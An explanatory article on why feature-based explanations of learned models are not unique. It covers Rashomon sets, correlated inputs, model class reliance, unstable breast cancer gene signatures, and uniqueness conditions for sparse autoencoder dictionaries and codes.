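# Why explanations of a learned model by its features are not unique, and what can be done about it

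## What does it mean for a model's features not to be uniquely determined?

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets them by reducing a loss, which measures how badly the model's outputs match the data. Large models have billions of parameters, and nobody can tell what such a model has learned by reading the raw numbers. Interpretability researchers therefore describe models in larger units called features. Several different sets of features often fit the same model, or the same data, equally or almost equally well. The fit alone then gives no reason to prefer one set over another.

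### Features, concepts and explanations

A feature, in the broad sense, is a unit in which someone explains a model. The simplest features are the model's inputs. In a model that predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan, income and age are features, and a list of their weights may serve as the explanation. With neural networks, researchers also look inside the model. For every input, a network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, layer by layer before it produces an output. A direction in the space of these activations may stand for some property, and it can then serve as a feature. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that "feature" can mean in this work: a single neuron (one entry in a list of activations), a direction in the space of activations, an element of a dictionary learned by a separate method, or a node in a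 circuit. Each is something inside the model that a researcher can change on purpose.

The property is usually a concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a concept as a reusable unit of information that can be recognised in different contexts, such as the colour red. The definition allows for concepts that humans have no words for. A concept definition is the rule that determines which inputs count as instances. "Financial distress" could mean two missed payments, or debts above half of income, and the two rules might agree on every borrower in a given data set. Barez and colleagues also warn that finding a feature for a concept does not show that the model represents the concept only in that way. For example, a known direction steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests, but the model may also represent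 refusal in other ways.

An explanation, finally, is a simpler stand-in for the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes this precise with three choices: the questions that the explanation should answer about the model, the forms that an explanation may take, and a measure D of the error in an answer. An explanation e then has the score

L(e) = the average, over the questions q, of D(the model's answer to q, e's answer to q),

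and the best explanation is the one with the lowest score. If only one explanation reaches the minimum, apart from differences that everyone has agreed to ignore, the task is identifiable.

### Two identical inputs

The term "identifiable" comes from statistics, where it describes a parameter whose different values always produce different probability distributions of the data. Unlimited observations would therefore be enough to determine its value. The mean of a normal distribution is identifiable, but it is easy to construct a parameter that is not.

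Suppose that two thermometers have always shown the same reading x, and that the quantity to predict is 2x. A linear model gives the thermometers the weights w₁ and w₂ and predicts w₁x + w₂x, which is (w₁ + w₂)x. Its mean squared error is

(2 − w₁ − w₂)² × the average of x²,

and this is zero whenever the weights sum to 2. The pairs (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) therefore make the same prediction on every record. So does (5, −3), and so does every other point on that line. More records of the same kind do not help, because each repeats the one equation. The data fix the sum of the weights and leave their difference entirely open, a situation that statisticians call partial identification.

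The three pairs give conflicting explanations. With (2, 0) the model relies only on the first thermometer, while with (0, 2) it ignores that thermometer. The models' predictions also differ whenever the two readings differ. If the true temperature is 10 and the second thermometer breaks and shows 0, the three models predict 20, 10 and 0. Some penalties on the weights would single out one point on the line, but the penalty would then determine the choice, not the data.

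### Ties within a tolerance

Exact duplicates are rare in real data and near-duplicates are common. Let the second thermometer carry a small random error with variance 0.01, rescale the first so that its readings have mean 0 and variance 1, and let the target be twice the first reading. The loss becomes

(2 − w₁ − w₂)² + 0.01 × w₂².

Now (2, 0) is the single best answer, with a loss of 0, while (1, 1) has a loss of 0.01 and (0, 2) a loss of 0.04. The weights are technically identifiable, but the target has a variance of 4, so even (0, 2) leaves only 1 per cent of that variance unexplained. If the target were noisy, a modest sample might not be enough to distinguish the three.

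Explanations, or models, are near-equivalent when their scores differ by less than a stated tolerance. For models the standard formal object is the Rashomon set, named after Kurosawa's film of conflicting testimonies. It contains every model f in a chosen class whose loss lies within ε of the best:

R(ε) = all f with L(f) ≤ L(best) + ε.

*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives a drop in accuracy of 1 to 3 per cent as a typical ε. A tolerance of 0 admits one of the three thermometer models, 0.02 admits two and 0.05 admits all three. Increasing ε can only add models to the set, as *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) notes, so calling two models "equally good" means little without a stated tolerance. The full set is generally infeasible to compute for neural networks, so researchers instead train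 a pool of models and keep those within ε of the best in the pool. This shows only the part of the set that their training procedure reaches.

A small difference in loss also doesn't mean that two explanations are similar. For example, (2, 0) and (0, 2) differ in loss by only 0.04 but assign the two thermometers opposite roles.

### Sparse autoencoders, and differences that do not matter

With inputs, at least the list of candidate features is given. Inside a network researchers have to find the features first, and a common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features out of a large learned set. It has two parts. An encoder turns the activations h into a code z, and a decoder turns the code back into an approximation ĥ:

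z = σ(Wh + b), ĥ = Dz + b′.

The matrices W and D and the offsets b and b′ come out of training. The function σ sets most entries of z to zero, which makes the code sparse. Each column of D is one feature direction, and the columns together form the dictionary. The classic version minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second penalizes active features by adding up the absolute sizes of the entries in the code, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries. For a sense of scale, in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained dictionaries of 4,096 features, with 40 active at a time, on activations of 768 numbers each from Pythia-160M, a small open language model.

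Two SAEs can have different parameters and still give the same explanation. Renumbering the features and reordering the code to match doesn't change the explanation. Neither does doubling a column of D and halving its entry in the code, which leaves the product Dz the same. This rescaling is a problem in training, because an SAE could avoid the penalty by shrinking its codes and lengthening its columns, without becoming any sparser. Barez and colleagues give this as the reason researchers usually hold every column at length 1.

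A feature's sign is similarly undetermined. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) ask whether a feature for an object's horizontal position should run from left to right or from right to left. Nothing could determine the answer. This freedom exists only where codes may be negative. Many SAEs produce only zero or positive codes, so they treat a direction and its opposite as two separate features.

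Whether a difference is harmless depends on what the features are for. The number of a learned feature is only a label, but the thermometers exist outside the model, so (2, 0) and (0, 2) are different solutions. Rotating all the axes of a representation together preserves every distance between activations, which is fine for someone who only wants to know which inputs the model treats as similar. But if someone has named each axis, the names no longer apply, because every new axis mixes several old ones. Claims of identifiability therefore use "up to" to specify which differences they ignore. For example, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues restate an earlier result that perfect training on unlimited data would fix the last hidden representation of a GPT-type language model up to an unknown linear transformation. This is a strong result about the space as a whole, but it leaves the individual axes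 undetermined.

### Several models, or several explanations of one model

People often use the same name for two different situations. In one, several trained models fit the same data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that two models with indistinguishable accuracy can yield contradicting attributions, which are scores for how much each part of an input contributed to the output. This can happen even when the method of explanation is sound. The models with weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) work differently, so correct explanations of them will contradict each other.

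In the other situation, the model is fixed. Suppose we can inspect the thermometer model, with weights (1, 1), and want a shorter explanation that uses a single input. "Twice the first reading" and "twice the second reading" both reproduce every prediction on the data. Both are wrong about what happens if the first thermometer alone rises by one degree. The model's output rises by 1, while the first explanation implies 2 and the second implies 0. The ambiguity came from the questions and the permitted forms of answer, which is why *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats identifiability as a property of the task and the system together, not of the network alone. The paper also distinguishes non-identifiability from ordinary estimation error, which shrinks as the sample grows. More data can't separate two explanations that tie on every permitted question.

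Every SAE training run depends on a seed, the number that fixes its random choices. If two seeds give two dictionaries for the same network, the result is two explanations of one unchanged network. This can be confused with a case of several models because SAEs are themselves trained models.

Circuits are not uniquely determined either. A network's operations form a graph whose nodes are components or features and whose edges are the flow of information between them. A circuit is a part of this graph that is said to produce a given behaviour. Researchers typically test a circuit's faithfulness, meaning how closely the output still matches the full model's when everything outside the circuit is disabled. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to enumerate the candidate circuits, and found several in a single trained network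 that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly.

Different explanations of the same model do not always conflict, because a coarse account and a detailed one can both be right. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) observes that a circuit has different interpretations if the level of detail can vary; at the extreme, the circuit is a trivial interpretation of itself. Méloux and colleagues therefore call two explanations incompatible only if they address the same behaviour and simplify it in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Some of the variation in published circuits comes from the analyst's decisions. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven such decisions, all defensible, and concludes that circuit-level evidence is not robust to these changes.

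### Repeatable and true

Suppose that the runs did agree. It would be tempting to conclude that they had found the features that are really there, and Nelson, Fumero and colleagues separate two properties to block that step. Statistical identifiability is about consistency. For any two solutions f and f′ that minimise the loss, some allowed transformation T, such as a reordering, brings them together:

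‖f − T(f′)‖ ≤ ε.

Structural identifiability is about correctness. It assumes that some hidden structure u lies behind the data, and requires that every solution match it after an allowed transformation:

‖T(f) − u‖ ≤ ε.

This ε measures a distance between representations, whereas the tolerance in a Rashomon set applies to the loss. The structural notion has its own origins in econometrics, where Koopmans and Reiersøl asked in 1950 whether the observed data could have come from only one structure within a model. They assumed that the model contains the true structure, which the textbook definition in statistics does not require.

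Correctness implies consistency. If two solutions are each within δ of the true solution u, up to an allowed transformation, and these transformations preserve distances, as reorderings and rotations do, then the two solutions are within 2δ of each other, again up to an allowed transformation. This makes comparing runs a useful test, because if two runs differ by more than 2δ under every allowed transformation, at least one of them is more than δ from u.

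A uniquely determined answer can still be wrong. For example, if y = x² and x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a straight line fitted to enough data will always arrive at y = x − 1/6. At x = 0 this line predicts a negative value, although y is never negative. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues use this kind of misspecified regression as an example, in which the fit recovers the linear function nearest to the truth. An SAE could fail in the same way, by returning the same dictionary on every run for a network whose computation does not consist of sums of fixed directions.

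Consistency is nonetheless the property that researchers can measure, because they can train a dictionary twice and compare the results. They have no list of a language model's true concepts to check a dictionary against. The paper on identifiable SAEs therefore adopts the statistical definition. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of an SAE's features stay the same across seeds.

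Agreement between runs can mislead if the runs are too alike. Suppose gradient descent, the usual training method, fits the weights for the two identical thermometers. Each step changes both weights by the same amount, so their difference stays at its starting value. Training always ends at (1, 1) if it starts from (0, 0), and at (1.5, 0.5) if it starts from (1, 0). A hundred runs from (0, 0) would give exactly the same weights even though the data don't determine them, and only a change of starting point would reveal the other solutions on the line.

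## Why can equally accurate models rely on different inputs?

Statisticians found rival explanations in models with named inputs long before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) used the term "Rashomon effect" for the problem that a class of functions often contains many different equations with about the same minimum error.

Breiman's main example is the choice of inputs for a linear regression. With 30 candidate variables, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five. Analysts usually keep the subset with the lowest sum of squared errors, but many other subsets generally come within 1 per cent of it. Breiman writes out three hypothetical equations of this kind, which together use 14 different variables. Only one variable appears in two of them, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one and −13.2 in the other. Three analysts who each published a different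 one of these equations would therefore disagree almost completely about which variables matter.

The effect also occurs in decision trees and neural networks. Breiman found that removing a random 2 to 3 per cent of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from random starting weights, on data with only three inputs, and got 32 distinct solutions of about equal accuracy.

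Breiman was attacking the common statistical practice of assuming that a particular random process generated the data, fitting its coefficients, and treating them as facts about nature. If several such models fit equally well, the fit cannot show which one generated the data. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, counts this among Breiman's key arguments. The observation was older, and Breiman quotes McCullagh and Nelder's warning, in a 1989 textbook, that data often support several models almost equally well.

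### How correlation produces near-ties

Suppose that an outcome y depends on an input x₁ plus noise, and that a second input x₂ has a correlation of 0.99 with x₁ and no other connection with y. In a regression on a single input, the share of variance explained, R², is the square of the correlation between that input and y. The correlation of x₂ with y is 0.99 times that of x₁, which gives

R²(x₂) = 0.99² × R²(x₁) ≈ 0.98 × R²(x₁).

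If x₁ explains 50 per cent of the variance, x₂ explains 49 per cent. With 100 records of normally distributed data, x₂ fits better than x₁ by chance in about one sample in four. It takes nearly 800 records to bring that rate below one in forty.

The amount of noise also matters. In samples of 100 records, x₂ would win about one time in forty if x₁ explained 90 per cent of the variance, but about four times in ten if x₁ explained 10 per cent. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) treats noisy outcomes as a general cause of the Rashomon effect. Noise makes a model's loss vary more from sample to sample, so it is harder to tell from the training data which model will do best on new records.

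There are more near-ties when more inputs have substitutes. If five independent inputs each explain 10 per cent of the variance and each has a stand-in like x₂, choosing one input from each pair gives 2⁵ = 32 models. The best model uses the five original inputs and explains 50 per cent of the variance. The worst uses the five stand-ins, so it shares no inputs with the best, and it explains 49 per cent. Sixteen of the 32 models have a squared error within Breiman's margin of 1 per cent of the best model's.

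### Four features out of nineteen

For a small data set it is possible to score every subset and count the near-ties exactly. Coker, Rudin and King (2018), in *A Theory of Statistical Inference for Ensuring the Robustness of Scientific Results*, did this for a data set that earlier papers on feature selection had used, with 19 variables recorded for 40 winged aphids. There are 3,876 ways to choose four of the 19. (Larger problems need exact search methods that list the near-optimal models without checking every candidate.)

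The task was to summarise the data, with no outcome to predict. Coker and colleagues used principal component analysis, which replaces correlated variables with a few uncorrelated combinations that carry most of the variance. They computed scores on the first four combinations from all 19 variables and again from the four chosen variables, then shifted, rotated and rescaled one set of scores to fit the other as closely as possible. The loss is the remaining mismatch, on a scale from 0 to 100.

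| Loss allowed above the minimum | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| 0.59 | at least one subset with no feature in common with the best subset |
| 1.66 | subsets that between them include each of the 19 features |
| 7.65 | more than 92 per cent of the 3,876 subsets |

The widest tolerance, 7.65, is the largest difference in loss between the subsets of these features that fourteen published selection methods had chosen. Only three of those methods are designed to minimise this loss, so the tolerance is generous and the 92 per cent is less surprising than it looks. The result at 0.59 is stronger evidence, because an analyst could replace all four features and lose about half a point out of 100. Four of the 19 features appear in none of the published subsets, yet each belongs to some subset within 1.66 of the best, so comparing only the published choices would have missed much of this freedom. The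 counts are exact for these 40 insects and this loss, but a loss based on prediction could give quite different ones.

### Reliance across all good models

If many models are equally good, an analyst can ask how much any good model relies on a given input. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) introduces a way to measure this. Nobody knows the best possible model in advance, so the paper defines a Rashomon set as every model in the class whose expected loss is at most ε above that of a reference model. The reference could be a rule already in use, such as a hospital's flowchart for judging how severe an injury is. If the reference belongs to the class, its expected loss is at least as high as the best model's, so the set contains every model within ε of the best.

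For each model they then scramble one input, giving each record the value from some other record. The input keeps its overall distribution but no longer carries any information about the outcome. Model reliance is the ratio

MR(f) = loss of f with the input scrambled / loss of f on the original data.

A value of 1 means that the model does not rely on the input, and a value of 2 means that scrambling the input doubles the loss. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest model reliance in the Rashomon set.

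The two thermometers from the previous section show how wide this range can be. If the second thermometer keeps its small error and the target gains noise with variance 1, the weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) have losses of 1, 1.01 and 1.04. Their reliance on the first thermometer is 9, about 3, and 1. The weights (4, −2) also have a loss of 1.04, but their reliance is about 32. With a tolerance of 0.05, a good model may therefore ignore the first thermometer or depend on it heavily.

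A narrower range of reliance would be more useful. If even the highest reliance is low, an analyst can drop the input with little loss of accuracy. If the lowest is high, every good model in the class relies heavily on the input.

An older way to test an input's importance is to retrain the model without it and check whether the loss rises. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues, 2023) points out that this fails when the model can use a correlated input instead. Dropping the first thermometer raises the loss only from 1 to 1.04, and dropping the second does not raise it. The test would rate both as unimportant, although together they explain four-fifths of the target's variance.

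Fisher and colleagues also propose a conditional version of reliance, which scrambles an input only among records with the same values for the other inputs. This isolates the information that no other input provides. For the model (2, 0), reliance on the first thermometer falls from 9 to about 1.08. But exact matches are rare when inputs are continuous or numerous, and the estimate then needs further assumptions.

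Different types of model can also rely on different inputs on real data. Rudin and colleagues compared several types on 23 features of people's credit histories, which the credit-scoring company FICO released for a competition on predicting loan defaults. Each of the last three columns shows how much each model relies on one input.

| Model | Test accuracy | External risk estimate | Credit inquiries in the last six months | Share of revolving credit in use |
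|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.723 | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine | 0.727 | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 0.731 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 0.738 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

The accuracies differ by 1.5 percentage points, and each is uncertain by about 2 points. The share of revolving credit in use is the most important of the three inputs for logistic regression, but scrambling it makes no difference to the additive model. The full range is at least as wide as the spread of values in each column, but four models are not enough to determine it.

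Sometimes researchers can use the range to answer a question that they couldn't answer with any single model. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Fisher and colleagues could not inspect it, so they used criminal records from Broward County, Florida, to fit a flexible class of models that predict the score itself. They then computed how heavily any good model in that class could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the score. The argument assumes that at least one good model in the class relies on these inputs as much as COMPAS does.

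The range is an estimate and can be unstable. Donnelly and colleagues drew 500 resamples from a simulated data set of 124 records, and the number of models in the Rashomon set varied from ten to more than ten thousand. On a scale where 0 means no importance, the range for one input was −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample, which suggests that a model can be good without relying on the input. In another resample it was 0.33 to 0.36, which suggests that every good model relies on it. Their measure, the Rashomon Importance Distribution, therefore averages over resamples as well as models.

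### Gene lists for breast cancer

In 2002 van 't Veer and colleagues published a list of 70 genes whose activity in a tumour helped predict whether breast cancer would spread within five years. Other groups produced lists that also predicted survival, but the lists had very few genes in common. Two of the studies shared only two genes. The obvious possible explanations were differences in patients, equipment and methods.

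Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, removed those differences by applying van 't Veer's method to van 't Veer's data. The method ranks genes by their correlation with the outcome in a training group and builds a classifier from the top 70. Ein-Dor and colleagues also built classifiers from genes 71 to 140, 141 to 210 and so on. Seven of these lower-ranked sets predicted as well as the top 70, including one made of genes 701 to 770. They then repeated the exercise with 1,000 random divisions of the 96 patients into 77 for training and 19 for testing. In more than 70 per cent of the divisions, at least one lower-ranked set matched the top 70 or did better. These comparisons are coarse, because with only 19 test patients, one extra mistake changes the test error by about 5 percentage points.

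The top 70 genes also depended heavily on which patients were in the training group. Any two training groups of 77 out of 96 patients share at least 58 patients, yet their lists shared only 33.7 genes on average. When the researchers drew patients with replacement, to imitate independent samples, the average overlap fell to 12.2 genes. The corresponding Jaccard indices (the size of the overlap divided by the size of the union) are about 0.32 and 0.10.

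The explanation is much the same as for x₁ and x₂. Of the 5,852 genes analyzed, 1,234 had a detectable correlation with the outcome. The top genes had correlations between 0.3 and 0.5, and with 77 patients the typical sampling error was about 0.1, which is enough to reshuffle the ranking. More data would help, but Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany later calculated that breast cancer studies would need several thousand patients for two lists to share half their genes.

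Many genes predict breast cancer outcome largely because their activity follows a common factor, cell proliferation, which is the rate at which cells divide. In *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) found that more than 90 per cent of randomly chosen sets of over 100 genes predicted the outcome. Of 47 published breast cancer sets, 28 did not predict it significantly better than random sets of the same size. The researchers then built an index of proliferation from genes whose activity rises and falls with a standard proliferation marker. In a cohort of 295 patients, 58 per cent of the genes measured correlated with this index. Adjusting for it removed almost all of the predictive power of both the random and the published sets.

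A gene's place on a list that predicts well is therefore weak evidence that the gene drives the disease. Ein-Dor and colleagues had warned against choosing targets for treatment from the top 70 alone. The lists agree better at a coarser level. *Pathway analysis reveals functional convergence of gene expression profiles in breast cancer* compared the 70-gene list with another, based on how cells respond to wounds. They shared only two genes but 142 modules, which are groups of genes that earlier studies had linked to cancer. Some of that agreement may come from proliferation, since the activity of so many genes varies with it.

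## Why can the same activations be split into features in several ways?

A regression on genes or credit records starts with variables given in advance, but an SAE has to learn its feature directions and its codes together from the activations, so it allows more alternative solutions.

SAE dictionaries are also overcomplete, which means that they contain more features than the activations have dimensions. Researchers choose this because networks seem to store more concepts than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, point out that the feature vectors must then be linearly dependent. Some nonzero combination v of features therefore adds up to nothing, so that Dv = 0, and adding any multiple of v to a code leaves the reconstruction unchanged:

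D(z + tv) = Dz.

With 4,096 features and activations of 768 numbers, there are at least 4,096 − 768 = 3,328 independent choices of v. An SAE can use only a few features at a time, and most of these alternative codes use far more, so sparsity should rule out most of them, but it does not always rule out all of them.

### Two sparse codes for one vector

Two dimensions and three features are enough to show the problem. Let a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) and a₃ = (1, 1)/√2, all of length 1. Then

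2a₁ + a₂ = (2, 1),

a₁ + √2·a₃ = (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 1).

Both codes are exact and use two features, so a TopK SAE that keeps two features would have the same loss with either. (A third code, 2√2·a₃ − a₂, also uses two features, but most SAEs don't allow negative coefficients.) The first two codes differ in the sum of their coefficients, which is 3 for the first and about 2.41 for the second, so the classic SAE penalty on that sum would favor the second.

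As with the two thermometers, the penalty would determine this choice, not the data. Suppose a₁ stands for "French", a₂ for "legal text" and a₃ for "contract", and the network produced this activation by adding two units of "French" to one of "legal text". The penalty would still favour "French" and "contract", because a₃ points in nearly the same direction as the activation (2, 1) and a₂ does not.

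The ambiguity disappears if the code may use only one feature. For example, the vector (3, 0) equals 3a₁ but is not a multiple of a₂ or a₃. Whether a sparse code is unique therefore depends on how many features it may use and how the feature directions are arranged.

### When is a sparse code unique?

The exact condition uses the spark of a dictionary, which Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, define as the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of features:

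spark(D) = the smallest number of nonzero entries in any z ≠ 0 with Dz = 0.

If spark(D) > 2k, no vector has two different codes with k or fewer active features. If z and z′ were two such codes, z − z′ would have at most 2k nonzero entries and D(z − z′) would be 0, which is impossible because any 2k columns of D are linearly independent. In the example, any two features are linearly independent but all three together are dependent, so the spark is 3. This guarantees unique codes for k = 1 but not for k = 2, which requires a spark of at least 5.

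*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that almost every dictionary passes this test when the number of dimensions is at least 2k. But checking a particular dictionary with 4,096 features and k = 40 would mean examining about 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 features, and nobody knows an efficient alternative.

Mutual coherence is much easier to compute. It is the largest overlap between two different features of length 1:

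μ(D) = the largest |dᵢ · dⱼ| with i ≠ j.

A standard result guarantees unique codes when μ < 1/(2k − 1). *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) uses this result in its analysis. In the example, μ is about 0.71, so the guarantee applies for k = 1, where the limit is 1, but not for k = 2, where the limit is 1/3.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it is very strict for SAEs of realistic size. For k = 40, it requires every overlap to be below 1/79, or about 0.013. But the largest overlap among d vectors in n dimensions is at least the square root of (d − n)/(n(d − 1)), which is about 0.033 for 4,096 vectors in 768 dimensions, so no dictionary of this size can meet the condition for more than 15 active features. With more than 15, the codes may still be unique, but the coherence condition can't be used to prove it.

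Neither test deals directly with error in the reconstruction. The restricted isometry property does. It holds at level δ if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse z, so that a code and its reconstruction always have nearly the same length. If this holds with δ < 1 for every z with up to 2k nonzero entries, then two codes with k active features that both reconstruct an activation to within ε can differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ). With ε = 0 the codes must be identical. With a larger ε, or with δ close to 1, they can be far apart. Checking this property is also intractable, because it again involves every combination of features.

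When some error is allowed, near-equivalent codes can exist even where the exact code is unique. If we add a third dimension to the example and tilt a₃ slightly into it, say to (1, 1, 0.1) divided by its length, the three features become linearly independent. The vector (2, 1, 0) then has only one exact code, 2a₁ + a₂. But the rival code gives (2, 1, 0.1), and its squared error of 0.01 is only 0.2 per cent of the vector's squared length. Actual SAEs make much larger errors. The TopK SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M had a mean squared error of 0.166 on activations scaled to length 1.

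### When the dictionary is unknown too

So far the dictionary has been fixed, but an SAE also has to find it. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that sparsity can determine both the dictionary and the codes. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapted this theorem to SAEs.

Let the dictionary have d features, with at most k active at a time, and let C(d, k) be the number of ways to choose k features from d. The adapted theorem states that there is a set of

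k · C(d, k)²

codes, called a witness set, with the following property. Suppose that two dictionaries D and D′ both have a spark above 2k, and that both reproduce exactly the activations that D generates from the witness set, using at most k features each time. Then D′ = DPS, where P reorders the columns and S rescales them. The codes match after the reverse changes. Hillar and Sommer's original is slightly stronger, because only the dictionary that generated the data has to satisfy the spark condition.

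The large number comes from a counting step in the proof. The witness set contains k · C(d, k) codes for each choice of k active features. A rival dictionary D′ has only C(d, k) such choices, so for each choice in D, at least k of its codes must share a choice in D′. The k examples with these codes span the same k-dimensional space in both dictionaries, so every space spanned by k features of D is also spanned by k features of D′. Intersecting these spaces then isolates the individual features. With k = 2, for example, the plane of features 1 and 2 meets the plane of features 1 and 3 only in the line of feature 1.

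Song and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data with 16 random features in 8 dimensions and three features active in each example. There are C(16, 3) = 560 ways to choose three features, so the witness set has 3 × 560² = 940,800 codes. They used 50,000 examples, about a nineteenth of that number, yet a TopK SAE recovered the true features with an average similarity of 0.97 out of 1.

The shortfall means that this version of the theorem does not cover the experiment. It does not mean that the data allowed a second solution, because the theorem gives a number that is enough, not the smallest number that would do. Other versions need far fewer examples:

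| Result | Codes needed for d = 16, k = 3 | How the codes must be arranged |
|---|---|---|
| Hillar and Sommer, designed codes | 940,800 | 1,680 for each of the 560 choices of features |
| Garfinkle and Hillar, designed codes | 17,936 | 1,121 for each of 16 choices |
| Hillar and Sommer, random codes | 2,240 | 4 for each of the 560 choices |

The last row fits the experiment best. The experiment's 50,000 random examples include about 89 for each choice of features, and 4 would be enough. The data therefore almost certainly had only one exact solution with three active features, and the gap between 0.97 and 1 must have another cause, such as imperfect training. Garfinkle and Hillar's total is also below 50,000, but their result requires more than 1,120 examples of some choices, and the experiment had far fewer of every choice. Their version also covers noisy data, where the error in the recovered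 dictionary grows at most in proportion to the noise.

Song and colleagues argue that TopK SAEs achieve consistent features because training pushes them towards the theorem's conditions. TopK limits the number of active features by construction, and training reduces the reconstruction error. Song and colleagues also assume that encoding Dz returns z for every sparse z, which they call a "round trip". This assumption implies the spark condition, because the encoder returns only one code for each reconstruction, so two different sparse codes cannot have the same reconstruction.

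For a language model this is only an ideal, because the reconstruction error is well above zero and training encourages the round trip without guaranteeing it. The amount of data is also a problem. There are about 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 active features from 4,096, while Nelson and colleagues trained on 512 million activations. The theorems may require more data than is necessary. In Garfinkle and Hillar's small simulations, recovery became almost certain with a small fraction of the examples that their theorem requires, but no one has shown how far that holds at the scale of a language model.

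### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

Nelson and colleagues prove that even if every training run returned the same dictionary, the codes could still differ. Their impossibility theorem states that there is a dictionary for which any continuous encoder with at most k active features has an alternative. This alternative also uses at most k features and reconstructs just as accurately, but it activates different features on some inputs.

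For k = 2 one can write such a dictionary down. Take d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1), and add d₃ and d₄, which are (1, ½) and (½, 1) scaled to length 1. Then

(5, 4) = 5d₁ + 4d₂ ≈ 4.47d₃ + 2.24d₄.

The two codes have no feature in common. The general proof adds k − 2 features at right angles to this plane and puts every other column of the dictionary inside the resulting k-dimensional space. Any encoder's reconstruction lies in that space, so either set of features can express it with the same error.

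This result shows that a repeatable dictionary need not give repeatable codes, which matters because people usually interpret an input by looking at which features are active. However, the result concerns one constructed dictionary that badly fails the spark condition, and the theorem does not imply that trained dictionaries resemble it.

In practice, too, SAEs can learn similar features but activate different ones on the same input. When Nelson and colleagues matched the features of separately trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, the average cosine similarity was 0.81, but the sets of active features had a Jaccard index of only 0.40. This difference may come from the encoders rather than the dictionaries, because an SAE's encoder computes the code in a single pass and can miss the best code even when there is only one. On artificial data, with an SAE that allows negative codes, the index was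 0.49 with the SAEs' own encoders and 0.91 when a step-by-step search algorithm chose the codes using the same dictionaries.

### Concepts that fill a plane or a curve

The uniqueness theorems assume that activations are sums of a few fixed directions, but some concepts don't fit that description. Bhalla and colleagues found that in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, the activations for days of the week lie roughly on a circle and those for colours form a curved surface. The position on these shapes affects the model's output. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples to the centre of the "Thursday" examples, the model's output probabilities also changed smoothly.

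A circle lies in a plane, and a plane has no preferred axes. If u and v are perpendicular directions of length 1 in the plane, the point at angle θ is

cos θ · u + sin θ · v.

Turning both axes through any angle φ gives new directions u′ and v′, and the same point is

cos(θ − φ) · u′ + sin(θ − φ) · v′.

Every choice of φ reproduces the circle exactly. The theorem doesn't help, because its proof isolates a feature by intersecting the planes that contain it. If u and v always appear together, there is no second plane to intersect, so the data determine the plane but not the axes within it. Nelson and colleagues exclude this case in their own positive result by assuming that no two features always occur together.

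An SAE can also represent the circle by dividing it into stretches, with each feature responding to one stretch. Bhalla and colleagues call this "tiling" and distinguish it from "capture", in which a small fixed group of features spans the whole shape. Seven features could each cover a day, or three could each cover a third of the week. The boundaries between the tiles could lie almost anywhere, so there are many possible tilings as well as many possible axes.

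To see which of these an SAE learns in practice, the researchers trained five types of SAE on Llama activations, with several dictionary sizes and sparsity levels, and analyzed those that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. No shape was represented by a compact group of features. Reconstructing a shape took many more features than the number of dimensions it occupies, and individual features covered overlapping stretches of it. For calendar years, most SAEs had some features that tracked the last digit, and so became active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. Someone who inspected only one last-digit feature might not realize that it was part of a representation of time.

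Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this freedom explains why SAEs with different seeds find different features. The geometry makes that plausible, but comparing types and sizes of SAE does not isolate the effect of the seed. The paper also acknowledges that it is unclear how well the idealised picture of smooth surfaces fits real activations.

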